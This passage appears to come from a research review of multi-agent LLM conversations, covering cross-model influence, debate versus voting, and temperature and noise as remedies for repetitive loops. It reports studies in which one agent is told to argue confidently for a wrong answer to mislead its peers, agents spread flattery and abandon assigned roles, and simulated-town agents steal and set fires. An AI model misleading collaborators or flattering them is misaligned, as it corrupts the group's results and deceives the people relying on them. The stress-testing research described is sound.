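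The models also influenced each other unequally. Claude Haiku moved least toward its partners, with an average pull of 0.266, and GPT-4.1 nano moved most, at 0.665. Haiku moved less than each of its five partners, although the difference from Qwen 3.5 was small enough to be due to chance. The figure for GPT-4.1 nano is much weaker evidence because it comes from only one pairing, with GPT-4o mini, so it doesn't show whether the model would move as much toward Claude or Grok.

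A high pull doesn't necessarily mean two models end up alike. When Nemotron talked to Claude Haiku, it moved more than half the way toward Haiku's end point along the line between them, but the two finished only 4% closer together. Much of the remaining distance was perpendicular to that line.

Pull can even be positive when the partner has had no influence. Suppose A usually ends at (0, 0), but its self-play reference conversation happened to end at (0, 5), and B's reference is at (10, 0). If A ends at (0, 0) in the mixed conversation, the formula gives a pull of 0.2, because (0, 0) is closer than (0, 5) to B's reference. A reference at (0, −5) would also give 0.2, so averaging over many topics doesn't remove the error. To correct for this, researchers can run each model with itself a second time, calculate the apparent pull in those runs, and subtract it. Without this correction, the pull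 figures are more useful for ranking models than for measuring exact amounts, and even the ranking is uncertain for models whose endings vary a lot.

Ko and Geiping did make a similar correction for off-axis movement. This movement averaged 0.817 for mixed pairs, compared with 0.752 when they replaced the mixed end points with the same models' self-play end points from other topics. Mixed pairs therefore went only slightly farther off the line than ordinary variation would take them, which is disappointing for anyone hoping that a second family will open up new ideas.

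### Habits that spread

To see what these movements meant in the text, Ko and Geiping had a judge model score every message for traits such as flattery and agreement. Claude Haiku scored highest for commenting on the conversation itself, at 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, followed by Qwen 3.5 at 0.12. The habit spread to Claude Haiku's partners, which scored 0.15 higher on average than in self-play.

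Flattery spread from some models to their partners. Partners of Gemini Flash Lite praised the other agent or the conversation more than they did in self-play, by 0.12, and Qwen 3.5 and GPT-4o mini had similar effects. Partners of Grok 4.1 and Claude Haiku flattered slightly less than in self-play. Agreement, which the judge scored from −1 to 1, varied even more. It was 0.28 lower than in self-play when the partner was Grok and 0.17 higher when it was Nemotron. A developer who adds a different model to reduce hasty agreement could therefore increase it by choosing the wrong one.

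In a debate about school uniforms, Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o mini began with polite acknowledgments and ended up repeatedly calling each other's dedication inspiring. Both models already had this habit, so mixing families did not prevent it. In a debate about banning phones in schools, Claude Haiku asked whether it and Gemini Flash Lite had really tested their consensus or were only reinforcing it. Claude had correctly identified the drift, but Gemini praised the question as a critical insight and joined in, and the two went on to talk more and more abstractly about their own discussion.

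Mixing did not keep agents in their roles either. After each turn, the agents filled in a questionnaire about their position. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move toward neutral answers whichever side they had started on, and GPT models assigned to oppose a proposal sometimes came to favor it. Grok stayed strongly supportive throughout. Across the study, average agreement rose from 0.28 in the opening turns to 0.69 in the last ones, vocabulary narrowed, and the conversations kept moving away from their opening topics.

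### Newer models and longer runs

Some people have posted informal transcripts of cross-model conversations online. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast invented a color and wrote a covenant and performed a ritual in its honor. Claude then wrote that they were probably in a loop, Grok continued anyway, and the exchange faded into near-silence. This anecdote fits Ko and Geiping's results quite well, since the conversation ended in a familiar way despite its unusual content.

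A reader of those transcripts also measured how well each file compressed, because repetitive text compresses more. The mixed files shrank by a factor of between 3 and 4, and most self-play files by a factor of 9 or more. These ratios alone don't show that mixed conversations are far less repetitive, because the files may differ in size, and a file that holds several similar conversations will compress better than a file that holds one. One self-play file shrank by a factor of only 1.2, probably because it contained hardly any text. A fair comparison would use one conversation per file, all of the same length.

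*Emergence World* (2026) reports a more systematic test with somewhat newer models. The researchers ran five simulated towns for 15 days, each with ten agents that could talk, vote on proposals, trade, steal and set fire to buildings. Four towns each used a single model. In the fifth, three agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash, three on Grok 4.1 Fast, two on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two on GPT-5-mini. The rules banned theft, violence and arson in every town. The test is only loosely comparable to two agents talking in a closed loop, because these agents could also act and had live weather and news.

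| Model | Share of actions that broke the rules, single-model town | Share in the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

The researchers conclude that agents partly adopt the norms of those around them. Grok's drop is the best evidence for this, though the all-Grok town died out within four days, so its rate covers only a short, violent period. Claude's increase amounts to 3 actions out of 8,168, too few to show that the other agents influenced it. The three Gemini agents in the mixed town had rates of 7.8%, 3.1% and 0.6%, a much larger spread than the difference between Gemini's averages in the two towns.

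The mixed town seemed less prone to hasty agreement. Agents in the all-Claude town cast 98% of their votes in favor of proposals, while approval in the mixed town was near 55%. But only three of the ten mixed agents survived, compared with all ten in both the all-Claude and the all-Gemini towns. The mixed town did better than the two worst single-model towns and worse than the two best. The researchers ran each version several times and got broadly similar outcomes, but the detailed figures come from one run of each.

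### Choosing a partner

Whether two models come from different families is a poor guide to how differently they will behave. In *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied very short exchanges in which one model replied to a forum post and another replied to both the post and the first reply. They compared four versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that differed only in post-training, the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. The version that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1 hedged, with words like "perhaps" and "might," in 34% of its replies to a copy of itself but only 16% of its replies to versions called Tülu. This gap of 18 percentage points was larger than any hedging gap they found between similarly trained models from four different families.

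Zhang and colleagues also scored how differently the members of a three-model group behaved, with 0 meaning no difference. A group of Llama, Qwen and Gemma scored 0.034, and a group of three Llama versions, including DeepSeek's, scored 0.251. When another Tülu version replaced DeepSeek's, the Llama group's score fell to 0.005. So different post-training doesn't guarantee variety either, and nearly all of the Llama group's advantage came from DeepSeek's unusual model. Whether that model still belongs to the Llama family is debatable, because another company retrained it.

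These scores are rough because they come from lists of telltale words. A judge model's judgments agreed only moderately with the word list for hedging in the Llama conversations, and hardly at all with the lists for disagreement and correction, which also count toward the group scores. Two replies are too few to show whether a difference in habits lasts through a long conversation.

Developers can give agents some different habits without using a second model. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which five copies of one model wrote answers to creative prompts and revised them over two rounds. The researchers assigned each copy its own way of thinking, such as emotional or analogical reasoning, and repeated that instruction in every round. Each copy also saw only the two answers least like its own. The researchers ran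 every prompt 15 times and scored how much the final answers varied, from 1 (all the same) to 15 (all different).

On a test of scientific ideas, Google's Gemma 3 12B scored 3.51 with this method, 2.44 after ordinary debate, and 2.66 when the copies did not talk. Compared with ordinary debate, the method hardly changed the quality of Gemma's answers, but it lowered the quality of Qwen3-8B's from 74.0 to 71.5 out of 100 on the same test. The first score compares separate runs, so it doesn't show whether the agents stayed different within a long conversation. The results suggest that giving agents lasting instructions and choosing what each one reads can matter as much as who made the model.

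Mixing models carries less risk when they never read each other's work. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) studied people who each wrote a short story or a hypothesis with help from an AI. More varied AI behavior, combined with closer back-and-forth between each person and the AI, helped keep the group's results diverse. In a conversation between models, by contrast, each model's habits enter the other's context at every turn.

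The best partner for a long conversation lacks the habit a developer wants to avoid and doesn't pick it up easily. Self-play shows which habits a model has, and mixed conversations show whether it keeps them with other models. By Ko and Geiping's figures, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash Lite would be a bad pair for resisting flattery, even though they come from different companies. Grok 4.1 would probably reduce agreement more, but its behavior shifted considerably toward its partners', so its effect might fade in a longer exchange. Claude Haiku resists its partners' influence best, but it could turn a discussion about phones in schools into one about the conversation itself.

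## Mixing model families in problem solving

On questions with a right answer, a team of different models usually does much better than a team of copies of its weakest member, and about as well as a team of copies of its strongest. Most of the benefit seems to come from combining the models' answers, and little from letting them talk. The evidence comes from short debates on test questions, so it is a weak guide to long, open-ended conversations.

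### How much the errors overlap

Suppose three voters each answer 100 yes-or-no questions, each gets 70 right, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the chance that the majority is right is

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

The first term is the chance that all three are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. But the same three voters could do much better or worse, depending on which questions each gets wrong:

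| Pattern of errors | Questions the majority gets right |
|---|---|
| No two voters are wrong on the same question | 100 |
| Errors are independent | about 78 |
| All three are wrong on the same 30 questions | 70 |
| Exactly two voters share every error | 55 |

In the last row, the 90 wrong votes fall in pairs on 45 questions, so the majority does worse than any single voter.

Copies of one model tend to share errors as well as habits, and models from different families may have fewer errors in common. A developer can check this on questions with known answers. If two models each get 30 out of 100 questions wrong, independent errors would overlap on about 9. An overlap of 25 would mean the second model adds very little, even if it comes from a different family. Different developers often train on similar text, so their models can easily learn the same misconceptions.

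A weak third voter can also cancel the benefit. Suppose two voters are each right 70% of the time, the third is right with probability *w*, and all errors are independent. The two stronger voters are both right on 49% of questions and disagree on 42%, where the third voter decides. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.49 + 0.42*w*, which is better than one strong voter only if *w* is above 0.5. If *w* is 0.4, the team's accuracy falls from 70% to about 66%. A weaker voter does less harm on questions with many possible answers, because wrong votes can split among them.

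Discussion adds another risk because a weak member can change the strong members' votes as well as cast its own. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) cites *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* for evidence that debate can lower accuracy even when stronger models outnumber weaker ones.

### Roster, samples and discussion

When a mixed team outperforms a single model, there are three possible reasons, and each needs its own comparison:

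- *A better roster.* The team may include a stronger model, or models with different errors. To test this, compare a vote over answers from several models with a vote over the same number of answers from the best one.
- *More samples.* A vote over nine answers usually beats one answer, even when all nine come from the same model. To test this, compare one answer from a model with a vote over several of its answers.
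- *The discussion itself.* Agents may correct each other's mistakes. To test this, compare the debate with an independent-sample vote over the same number of answers from the same models. This is a comparison at matched budget.

In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) show how easily the benefit of discussion can be confused with the benefit of collecting more answers. They tested 23 fairly small models with downloadable weights on arithmetic, school word problems, academic questions and common sense. On average, a single agent was right 80.4% of the time. Three copies of the same model debating for three rounds, which takes nine answers, reached 84.4%, four points higher. A vote over nine answers without discussion reached 84.8%.

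### The case for mixing

In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) first compared five debate methods with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks one model to reason step by step. Across 36 combinations of model and test, no debate method did significantly better than chain-of-thought prompting in more than 20% of cases. Each debate used copies of a single model, so the researchers suspected that a lack of variety was part of the problem.

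Their remedy, Heter-MAD, picks a model at random from a pool whenever an agent has to write something. (MAD stands for multi-agent debate.) In the experiment, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B each had a 50% chance, so an agent could write its first answer with GPT and revise it with Llama. Developers can add this to an existing debate method without changing the prompts. But with three agents, a quarter of the rounds would use only one of the two models by chance.

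Zhang and colleagues tried this with four debate methods and averaged the accuracy over nine tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming:

| Debate method | GPT-4o mini only | Llama 3.1 70B only | Mixed | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society of Minds | 74.3 | 69.9 | 76.7 | 6.4% |
| Exchange-of-Thought | 73.4 | 66.5 | 75.7 | 8.2% |
| ChatEval | 74.8 | 69.6 | 75.1 | 4.0% |
| AgentVerse | 75.7 | 68.4 | 74.0 | 2.7% |

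The reported gains are relative to the average of the two single-model teams. A developer who could use only the better model would care more about the differences from that model's team, which are 2.4, 2.3, 0.3 and −1.7 percentage points.

The details still support the idea that the two models' errors differ. In Society of Minds, a debate without roles or a judge, the mixed team beat both single-model teams on four of the nine tests and fell between them on the other five. On AGIEval, a collection of exam questions, it scored 70.1%, compared with 64.3% for the GPT team and 62.2% for the Llama team. Much of the improvement came from questions that only one of the single-model teams could solve, and the mixed team rarely solved questions that both had failed.

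However, Zhang and colleagues also report that GPT-4o mini working alone with step-by-step prompting averaged 77.0% on the same nine tests, slightly above the best mixed team. On the seven tests where voting was possible, a vote over its own answers averaged 80.4%, compared with 80.0% for the mixed Society of Minds. The comparison is a little unfair to the mixed team, because Society of Minds did not use step-by-step prompting and improved when it was added. The experiment also did not include a vote over answers that both models gave without discussion, so it can't show whether the gain came from mixing models or from the discussion.

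### Between the worst team and the best

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *M3MAD-Bench*, compared mixed teams with both the worst and the best single-model teams. They used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. (This is small by current standards.) LLM Debate is the same basic procedure as Society of Minds. Div-MAD has two agents argue opposite sides, and DMAD gives each agent a different method of reasoning. The figures are percentages of right answers, averaged over three tests of each kind:

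| Procedure and questions | Worst single-model team | Mixed team | Best single-model team |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Debate, text | 63.6 | 72.9 | 72.9 |
| Div-MAD, text | 45.9 | 62.4 | 66.2 |
| DMAD, text | 54.1 | 66.3 | 67.0 |
| LLM Debate, images | 29.3 | 61.9 | 62.6 |
| Div-MAD, images | 27.3 | 49.6 | 46.0 |
| DMAD, images | 26.3 | 58.3 | 63.2 |

Four of the six mixed teams fell between the worst and the best, one tied with the best, and one beat it. All six were closer to the best than to the worst. Mixing is therefore quite a good safeguard for a developer who doesn't know which model suits a task, but a developer who can test the models first has much less to gain. The gap to the best team may also be larger than the table shows. In the study's main results, a team of InternLM models using DMAD on text scored 70.6% on the same three tests, not 67.0%.

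Li and colleagues also read 100 failed debates to see what had gone wrong. In 65, agents had reinforced each other's mistaken assumptions. In another 17, a right answer had come up but was not chosen as the final answer. The sample was not limited to mixed teams, so it doesn't show how much mixing reduces either problem.

Bertalanič and Fortuna got less encouraging results from larger teams, made up of five agents running on one model and five on another. Each agent read the other nine agents' answers and revised its own, and after three rounds the team voted. For comparison, the same agents also did self-correction, in which each reconsidered its own answer without seeing the others'. The test questions came from GSM-Hard, which has school word problems with awkwardly large numbers, and MMLU-Hard, which covers difficult academic subjects such as college physics and formal logic.

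| Team and method | Test | Mixed team | Best single-model team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen and Llama, debate | GSM-Hard | 33.7% | 58.8% (Qwen) |
| Qwen and Llama, self-correction | GSM-Hard | 35.0% | 61.0% (Qwen) |
| Qwen and Llama, debate | MMLU-Hard | 48.3% | 60.7% (Qwen) |
| Qwen and Llama, self-correction | MMLU-Hard | 51.7% | 66.7% (Qwen) |
| Llama and Ministral, debate | GSM-Hard | 62.0% | 39.3% (Llama) |
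| Llama and Ministral, self-correction | GSM-Hard | 50.0% | 48.3% (Ministral) |
| Llama and Ministral, debate | MMLU-Hard | 48.0% | 62.0% (Ministral) |
| Llama and Ministral, self-correction | MMLU-Hard | 54.5% | 65.3% (Ministral) |

The mixed team trailed its best member's team in six of the eight comparisons. (The original table lists the 62.0% on MMLU-Hard as Llama's, but the study's main results show that it was Ministral's.) Both exceptions involve Llama and Ministral on GSM-Hard. In debate, that team scored 62.0%, compared with 39.3% for Llama alone and 20.7% for Ministral alone. It also scored 12 points higher than it did with self-correction, so the discussion itself probably helped in this case. The team had no such advantage on MMLU-Hard, so a developer could not have predicted the gain from the choice of models alone.

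At the opposite extreme, the team of Qwen and Llama scored 33.7%. A weak model dragging down a strong one in discussion can't explain most of the 25-point deficit, because the team reached only 35.0% when its members never read each other's answers. In the first round, before any exchange, at least one of the ten agents was right on only 19.3% of the questions, compared with 39.7% for ten copies of Qwen and 45.3% for ten copies of Llama. A single Qwen agent was right 25.6% of the time. Mixing alone is very unlikely to produce such a low first-round figure. A harder set of questions or a fault in the set-up is more likely, so the deficit is poor evidence against mixing. All the mixed-team results are preliminary, with only two pairs of models and 100 questions per test.

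The same records show that on MMLU-Hard, debate narrowed the teams' range of ideas and eliminated right answers, even though each team mixed two model families. At the start, at least one agent in the Qwen and Llama team had the right answer to 74.7% of the questions. This share fell to 65.0% after three rounds of debate but rose to 81.3% with self-correction. For the Llama and Ministral team, it started at 73.5% and fell to 65.5% with debate but rose to 85.0% with self-correction.

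Debate also used more tokens than self-correction. On GSM-Hard, the Qwen and Llama team used 16,275 tokens per question in debate, 3.0 times the 5,407 it used in self-correction. The Llama and Ministral team used 20,904 in debate, 2.2 times the 9,337 it used in self-correction. In the study's single-model teams, most of the extra tokens came from reading other agents' answers.

### Mixed debate against a mixed vote

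Comparing a mixed team's debate with a vote over its models' independent answers shows whether discussion adds anything beyond the mix of models. Ferreira and colleagues made this comparison on a large scale. They count 230 mixed teams, but 80 of these seem to have only voted, which would leave 150 that debated. The main set had 80 teams of three different models. Each team debated for three rounds, producing nine answers per question. In the matched vote, each model answered three times on its own, also producing nine.

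The debating teams averaged 88.4% and the votes 89.4%, a difference of 1.04 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 1.61). A second set of questions gave a similar difference of 0.93 points. Debate did better in only 83 of the 320 comparisons between a team and its matched vote. The loss is small, but discussion was meant to improve the results.

Teams of five agents drawn from four models did about as well in debate as in the vote. Debate clearly beat the vote only once, by 2.8 points on MMLU, for four-model teams with two copies of the weakest model. But Ferreira and colleagues report 20 such results across team types and tests, so one positive result could be luck.

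Accuracy depended mainly on how good the members were. The researchers graded each model as strong, middling or weak by its accuracy when working alone:

| Members of the team | Debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Three strong | 93.7% | 93.2% |
| Two strong, one weak | 91.7% | 92.2% |
| One strong, two weak | 87.4% | 89.3% |
| Three middling | 87.0% | 88.2% |
| One middling, two weak | 80.8% | 83.7% |
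| Three weak | 75.6% | 76.7% |

Only the all-strong teams did significantly better in debate, by 0.44 points. Scores fell most in teams with one middling and two weak members. This would be consistent with weak agents persuading stronger ones, though the averages don't show who changed whose mind. All of these teams combined different kinds of model, so the table shows that strength matters but not how much variety adds at a given strength.

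Variety did help teams correct mistakes through discussion. When the initial majority answer was wrong, mixed teams overturned it 63.7% of the time and single-model teams 42.9%. Mixed teams with weak or middling members sometimes beat their best member's solo accuracy by ten points or more. In those cases, debate gained an average of 13.5 points, but the matched vote gained 16.4, so the team's makeup and the extra samples could account for the whole improvement.

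For questions of this kind, these results suggest testing a vote over several good models first and adding discussion only if it is more accurate than the vote. If the agents do debate, two rounds may be enough. In ten of the mixed teams, average accuracy rose from 84.6% after the first answers to 87.2% after one exchange, then hardly changed through the fifth round.

Debate and voting can produce the same number of answers but differ in the total tokens and time they use. In the single-model comparison, both generated about the same number of tokens, but debate used 3.4 times as many when the tokens the model read were included, and took 1.6 times as long. A vote using as many total tokens as debate could include many more answers.

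The growing transcript can also bias the comparison. Some models reasoned at such length that the debates exceeded their context windows and left no room for a reply, and the scoring software counted the empty replies as wrong. In one comparison of single-model teams, this made debate look 1.84 points worse than voting. The gap shrank to 0.06 points when the researchers gave the models enough room, and they used corrected results for their main figures. A developer should check for empty or cut-off replies before blaming a mixed team's failures on persuasion.

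### Why discussion may add nothing on average

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) offers a mathematical explanation. In its model, each agent has a number of points for every possible answer, and its chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the points. An agent with three points for the right answer and two for a wrong one is right 60% of the time.

After each round, the agent reads the group's answers, including its own, and adds one point to an answer each time it appears. Suppose there are five agents, each with three of its five points on the right answer, and so a 60% chance of being right. On average, three of the five answers will be right, so the agent's expected chance in the next round is (3 + 3) / (5 + 5), which is still 60%. Its chance rises to 70% if four answers are right and falls to 50% if only two are.

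In general, let *a* be the agent's points for the right answer, *s* its total points, *n* the number of answers it reads, and *q* the average chance that those answers are right. Then

expected new chance = (a + nq) / (s + n).

If *q* equals the agent's current chance, *a*/*s*, the result is also *a*/*s*. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale, meaning that the expected next value always equals the present one. A single debate can still go well or badly, but discussion doesn't improve an agent's accuracy on average.

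Discussion can make the team's vote less accurate even when each agent's accuracy stays the same, because the agents' answers are no longer independent. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 68% of the time. If discussion makes all five give the same answer, the majority is right only 60% of the time.

Mixing families breaks one condition of this result, because a strong agent's teammates are less accurate than it is, but average accuracy still doesn't improve. Suppose a strong agent has four of its five points on the right answer, a weak one has two of five, and each reads both answers. Their expected chances of answering correctly move from 80% and 40% to about 74% and 46%. The weak agent gains what the strong one loses, so the average stays at 60%. Choi and colleagues also extend their proof to agents with different beliefs, using a measure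 of the whole group's belief that stays constant on average.

A remedy would have to break the assumption that agents give right and wrong answers equal weight by making right answers more persuasive, for example with a proof that the other agents can check. Choi and colleagues tested an extreme version in which the software had the right answer and stopped any agent that had given it from changing its answer. With five copies of Qwen2.5 7B and five rounds of debate, this raised average accuracy from 70.8% to 82.9%. The method can't be used in practice because it requires already knowing the answer.

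In a practical version, agents kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority. This reached 75.2%, better than ordinary debate but below the 76.9% from a simple vote over the first answers.

The model matches some real debates fairly well. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, the agents' average accuracy stayed almost flat from round to round. But in Ferreira and colleagues' debates, agents made helpful changes nearly twice as often as harmful ones (7.6% of the time versus 4.0%). Real agents can sometimes recognize a better argument, which the model does not account for. Choi and colleagues' only experiment with varied agents gave one language model several personas, so they did not test the theory on different model families.

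### A panel with a misleading member

An honest peer from another model family can help most when one member is actively misleading the others. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) studied three-agent panels debating for five rounds. They told one agent to argue confidently for a wrong answer chosen in advance. In some panels, they replaced one of the two honest agents with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights.

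To measure the damage, they counted how often at least one honest agent ended up wrong on questions that all the honest agents had first answered correctly. MATH-hard contains difficult mathematics problems, and SciBench covers science.

| Main model and test | No misleading member | One misleading member | One misleading member and an honest gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, MATH-hard | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
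| GPT-4.1, MATH-hard | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1, SciBench | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

The repair is impressive in the Llama panel, where the loss of right answers fell below the level with no misleading member. The other two rows are weaker evidence for mixing families because GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI.

Part of the improvement could come from the newcomer keeping its own right answers more reliably, because its answers count too. But that can't be the whole explanation for Llama. With two honest Llamas and a loss rate of 30.8%, the two must have lost an average of at least 15.4% of their right answers. With the newcomer present, the remaining Llama lost at most 6.1%. The second figure covers only questions that gpt-oss-120b also got right at first, and these may have been easier.

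Nilayam and colleagues did not test an equally capable replacement from Llama's own family or a vote without discussion, so the benefit may come from adding a stronger model, whatever its family. A developer who can identify the misleading agent should remove it instead.

The newcomer may also mislead the others. In Llama panels that started with three honest members, final accuracy was 42%. Replacing one Llama with an honest gpt-oss-120b raised it to 71%. The two remaining Llamas improved too, since they must have averaged at least 56% even if the newcomer answered every question correctly. But when the researchers told the newcomer to mislead, the Llamas' accuracy fell to 22%.

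Those figures give a rough break-even point. An honest newcomer adds 29 points and a misleading one removes 20, so including a newcomer helps on average if the chance that it is misleading is below 29 / (29 + 20), or about 59%. Nilayam and colleagues' own measure, the share of changed answers that end up wrong, gives a much more reassuring 98%. That share was already 89% in the all-Llama panel, so a misleading newcomer could hardly raise it, even though it cut the Llamas' accuracy almost in half.

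## Sampling noise and random changes to the text

Random noise is the easiest of the five remedies to try, because it may require changing only one setting. In the experiments so far, a moderate amount sometimes helped agents stop repeating the same words or actions. It did little to widen their range of topics, and a large amount turned their messages into nonsense.

Developers can add noise by raising the sampling temperature, which affects the choice of every token. They can also alter a finished message before the next agent reads it, for example by swapping some of its words, or alter what an agent observes, such as the reported result of its last action. Altering observations is the riskiest option because the agent may act on something false.

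### What temperature does

A model gives every possible next token a score. The software converts the scores into probabilities with the formula

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where z_i is the score of token *i*, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all tokens. As T approaches 0, the top token's probability approaches 100%.

Suppose that two agents are exchanging goodbyes and the next message can start with only three words:

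| Next word | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodbye | 4 | 98.0% | 84.4% | 62.9% |
| Farewell | 2 | 1.8% | 11.4% | 23.1% |
| Anyway | 1 | 0.2% | 4.2% | 14.0% |

Even at a temperature of 2, the message opens with some kind of goodbye 86% of the time, because two of the three words mean the same thing. The context can also outweigh the temperature. After twenty goodbyes, the score for "Goodbye" might be 10 instead of 4, which would make its probability 99.95% at a temperature of 1 and still 97% at 2. If "Anyway" came up once, the next agent would still see the twenty goodbyes and could easily say goodbye again.

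Raising the temperature further creates a different problem, because the model picks unsuitable tokens more often. Suppose 100,000 unsuitable tokens, each with a score of −12, are available in addition to those in the table. The model would pick one of them less than 1% of the time at a temperature of 1, but about 95% of the time at a temperature of 2.

Much software therefore discards unlikely tokens before choosing one. A common rule, top-p, keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a set share, such as 95%. Top-p works poorly at high temperatures, when unsuitable tokens are probable as a group. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) reports tests of several such rules on coding agents that could take up to 500 steps to fix a software issue. At ordinary temperatures, the agents fixed roughly half of the issues under every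 rule. In a rerun at temperatures of 1.5 and 2, agents using top-p fixed 2% and 0% of issues. Agents using top-nσ, which keeps only tokens whose original scores are close to the highest, fixed 56% and 60%.

A temperature of 1.5 can therefore be harmless or very damaging, depending on the sampling rule. These agents worked alone, so the test doesn't show whether the randomness that top-nσ allows would break a loop between two agents.

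### A paraphrase that keeps coming back

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, tried several kinds of randomness on a simple loop. A model paraphrased a text for 15 rounds, each time seeing only the latest version. The text settled into a two-step cycle, with each version closely resembling the one from two rounds earlier, even though there are many ways to reword a paragraph. In one example, GPT-4o mini alternated between "safeguard" and "protection" to describe the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate.

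The researchers measured this with a periodicity score:

τ = 1 − [d(T₃, T₁) + d(T₄, T₂) + … + d(T_M, T_{M−2})] / (M − 2)

Here T₁ to T_M are the successive versions, and *d* is an edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, scaled so that identical texts score 0 and completely different ones score 1. τ is 1 if every version is identical to the one from two rounds earlier. On English sentences, GPT-4o mini scored 0.83 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.60. A direct paraphrase differed from its source by about 0.68, so versions with no tendency to return to the text from two rounds earlier would score roughly 0.32.

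A text that stopped changing would also score 1, so a high score doesn't prove there is a cycle. Wang and colleagues also compared every version with every other and found that the odd-numbered and even-numbered versions formed two separate groups.

The two-step pattern probably occurs because rewording is easy to reverse. If a model's most likely rewording of sentence A is sentence B, its most likely rewording of B may well be A. When each version had to differ from the previous two, a three-step cycle appeared. Other reversible tasks also produced two-step cycles, including translating a text back and forth between English and Chinese, which scored 0.87.

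The cycle survived most of the disturbances:

- *Random prompts.* The software picked one of four prompts at random in each round, and the cycle continued. This was a weak test, since the prompts differed in little more than asking the model to "paraphrase," "rephrase," "rewrite" or "polish" the text. A longer prompt that demanded varied vocabulary and sentence structure lowered the score from 0.80 to 0.67.
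- *Alternating models.* The cycle also persisted when GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B took turns. Models from different families apparently prefer similar standard phrasings, just as some mixed pairs shared a habit of flattery.
- *Higher temperature.* With GPT-4o mini, raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.5 made successive versions differ more, but they still alternated. Higher settings produced nonsense.

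The temperature test may understate the effect of randomness. By default, the procedure generated ten candidate paraphrases in each round and kept the most probable one. If the researchers also did this at high temperatures, they removed some of the randomness that the higher temperature added.

They also tried changing 5% of the text after each round:

| Change to the text | Periodicity score |
|---|---|
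| None | 0.77 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 0.73 |
| Inserting or deleting words at random | 0.66 |
| Swapping words | 0.62 |

Replacing words with synonyms made little difference, probably because the models were mostly doing that already. Swapping the positions of words disturbed the sentence structure and had a larger effect, but the score stayed far above 0.32. The edits themselves may also account for some of the drop, if the researchers scored the text after changing it. Swaps are dangerous for working agents because a single one can turn "The buyer pays the seller" into "The seller pays the buyer", and the next agent has no way to detect that the change was noise.

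The last remedy changed how the software chose among the candidate paraphrases. Picking the least probable one reduced the cycling but lost more of the original meaning. Picking one at random also reduced the cycling, with little loss of meaning, and Wang and colleagues recommend this. But picking at random from several independent samples is the same as drawing one sample. The improvement probably comes from no longer favoring the most probable text, so the method offers little to a developer whose agents already send the first message they sample.

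### Temperature in conversations between agents

In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of temperature on open-ended conversations. Three copies of a model talked for 200 rounds without a topic or task, under a prompt that placed them in "an infinite space with no constraints or rules." The researchers ran each of four models at five temperatures, three times per combination. They counted the distinct words and measured the embedding distance between each block of ten rounds and the first block.

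Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased the vocabulary of Phi-4, a Microsoft model, about 36-fold, while its average distance from the opening fell from 0.15 to 0.02. The messages at temperature 2 mixed word fragments, computer code and scraps of several languages, so they would have scored very well on a check for repeated words despite being nonsense. An embedding model probably places one page of such text close to the next, so the low distance may reflect incoherence more than a narrow range of ideas.

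The moderate settings are more relevant to developers. This table shows how the average distance from the opening changed compared with the default temperature of 0.9:

| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1.2 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.022 | +0.046 | +0.062 | +0.007 |
| GPT-4-mini | −0.004 | +0.042 | −0.008 | −0.089 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.027 | −0.046 | −0.058 | −0.047 |
| Phi-4 | −0.022 | −0.074 | −0.080 | −0.145 |

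Kong and colleagues describe the pattern as a rough inverted U, with the most movement at intermediate temperatures. But the best setting differed by model, and none of the increases was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Three runs per setting could easily miss a modest benefit, but the results give no reason to expect a large one. The measure also counts any movement away from the opening as variety, and for agents with a brief to follow, that movement could be the drift a developer wants to prevent.

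Other ways of adding variety did no better. Inserting unrelated passages into the prompts every 30 rounds changed the conversation only briefly, as shorter injections often did in Kaplanski's loops. The researchers also tried a method that penalized any token that would make a message resemble the previous three rounds. Llama 3 8B then used more varied words, but its average distance from the opening was 0.110, compared with 0.144 under ordinary sampling. This method always picks the highest-scoring token after the penalty, so it also removed the ordinary randomness, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes.

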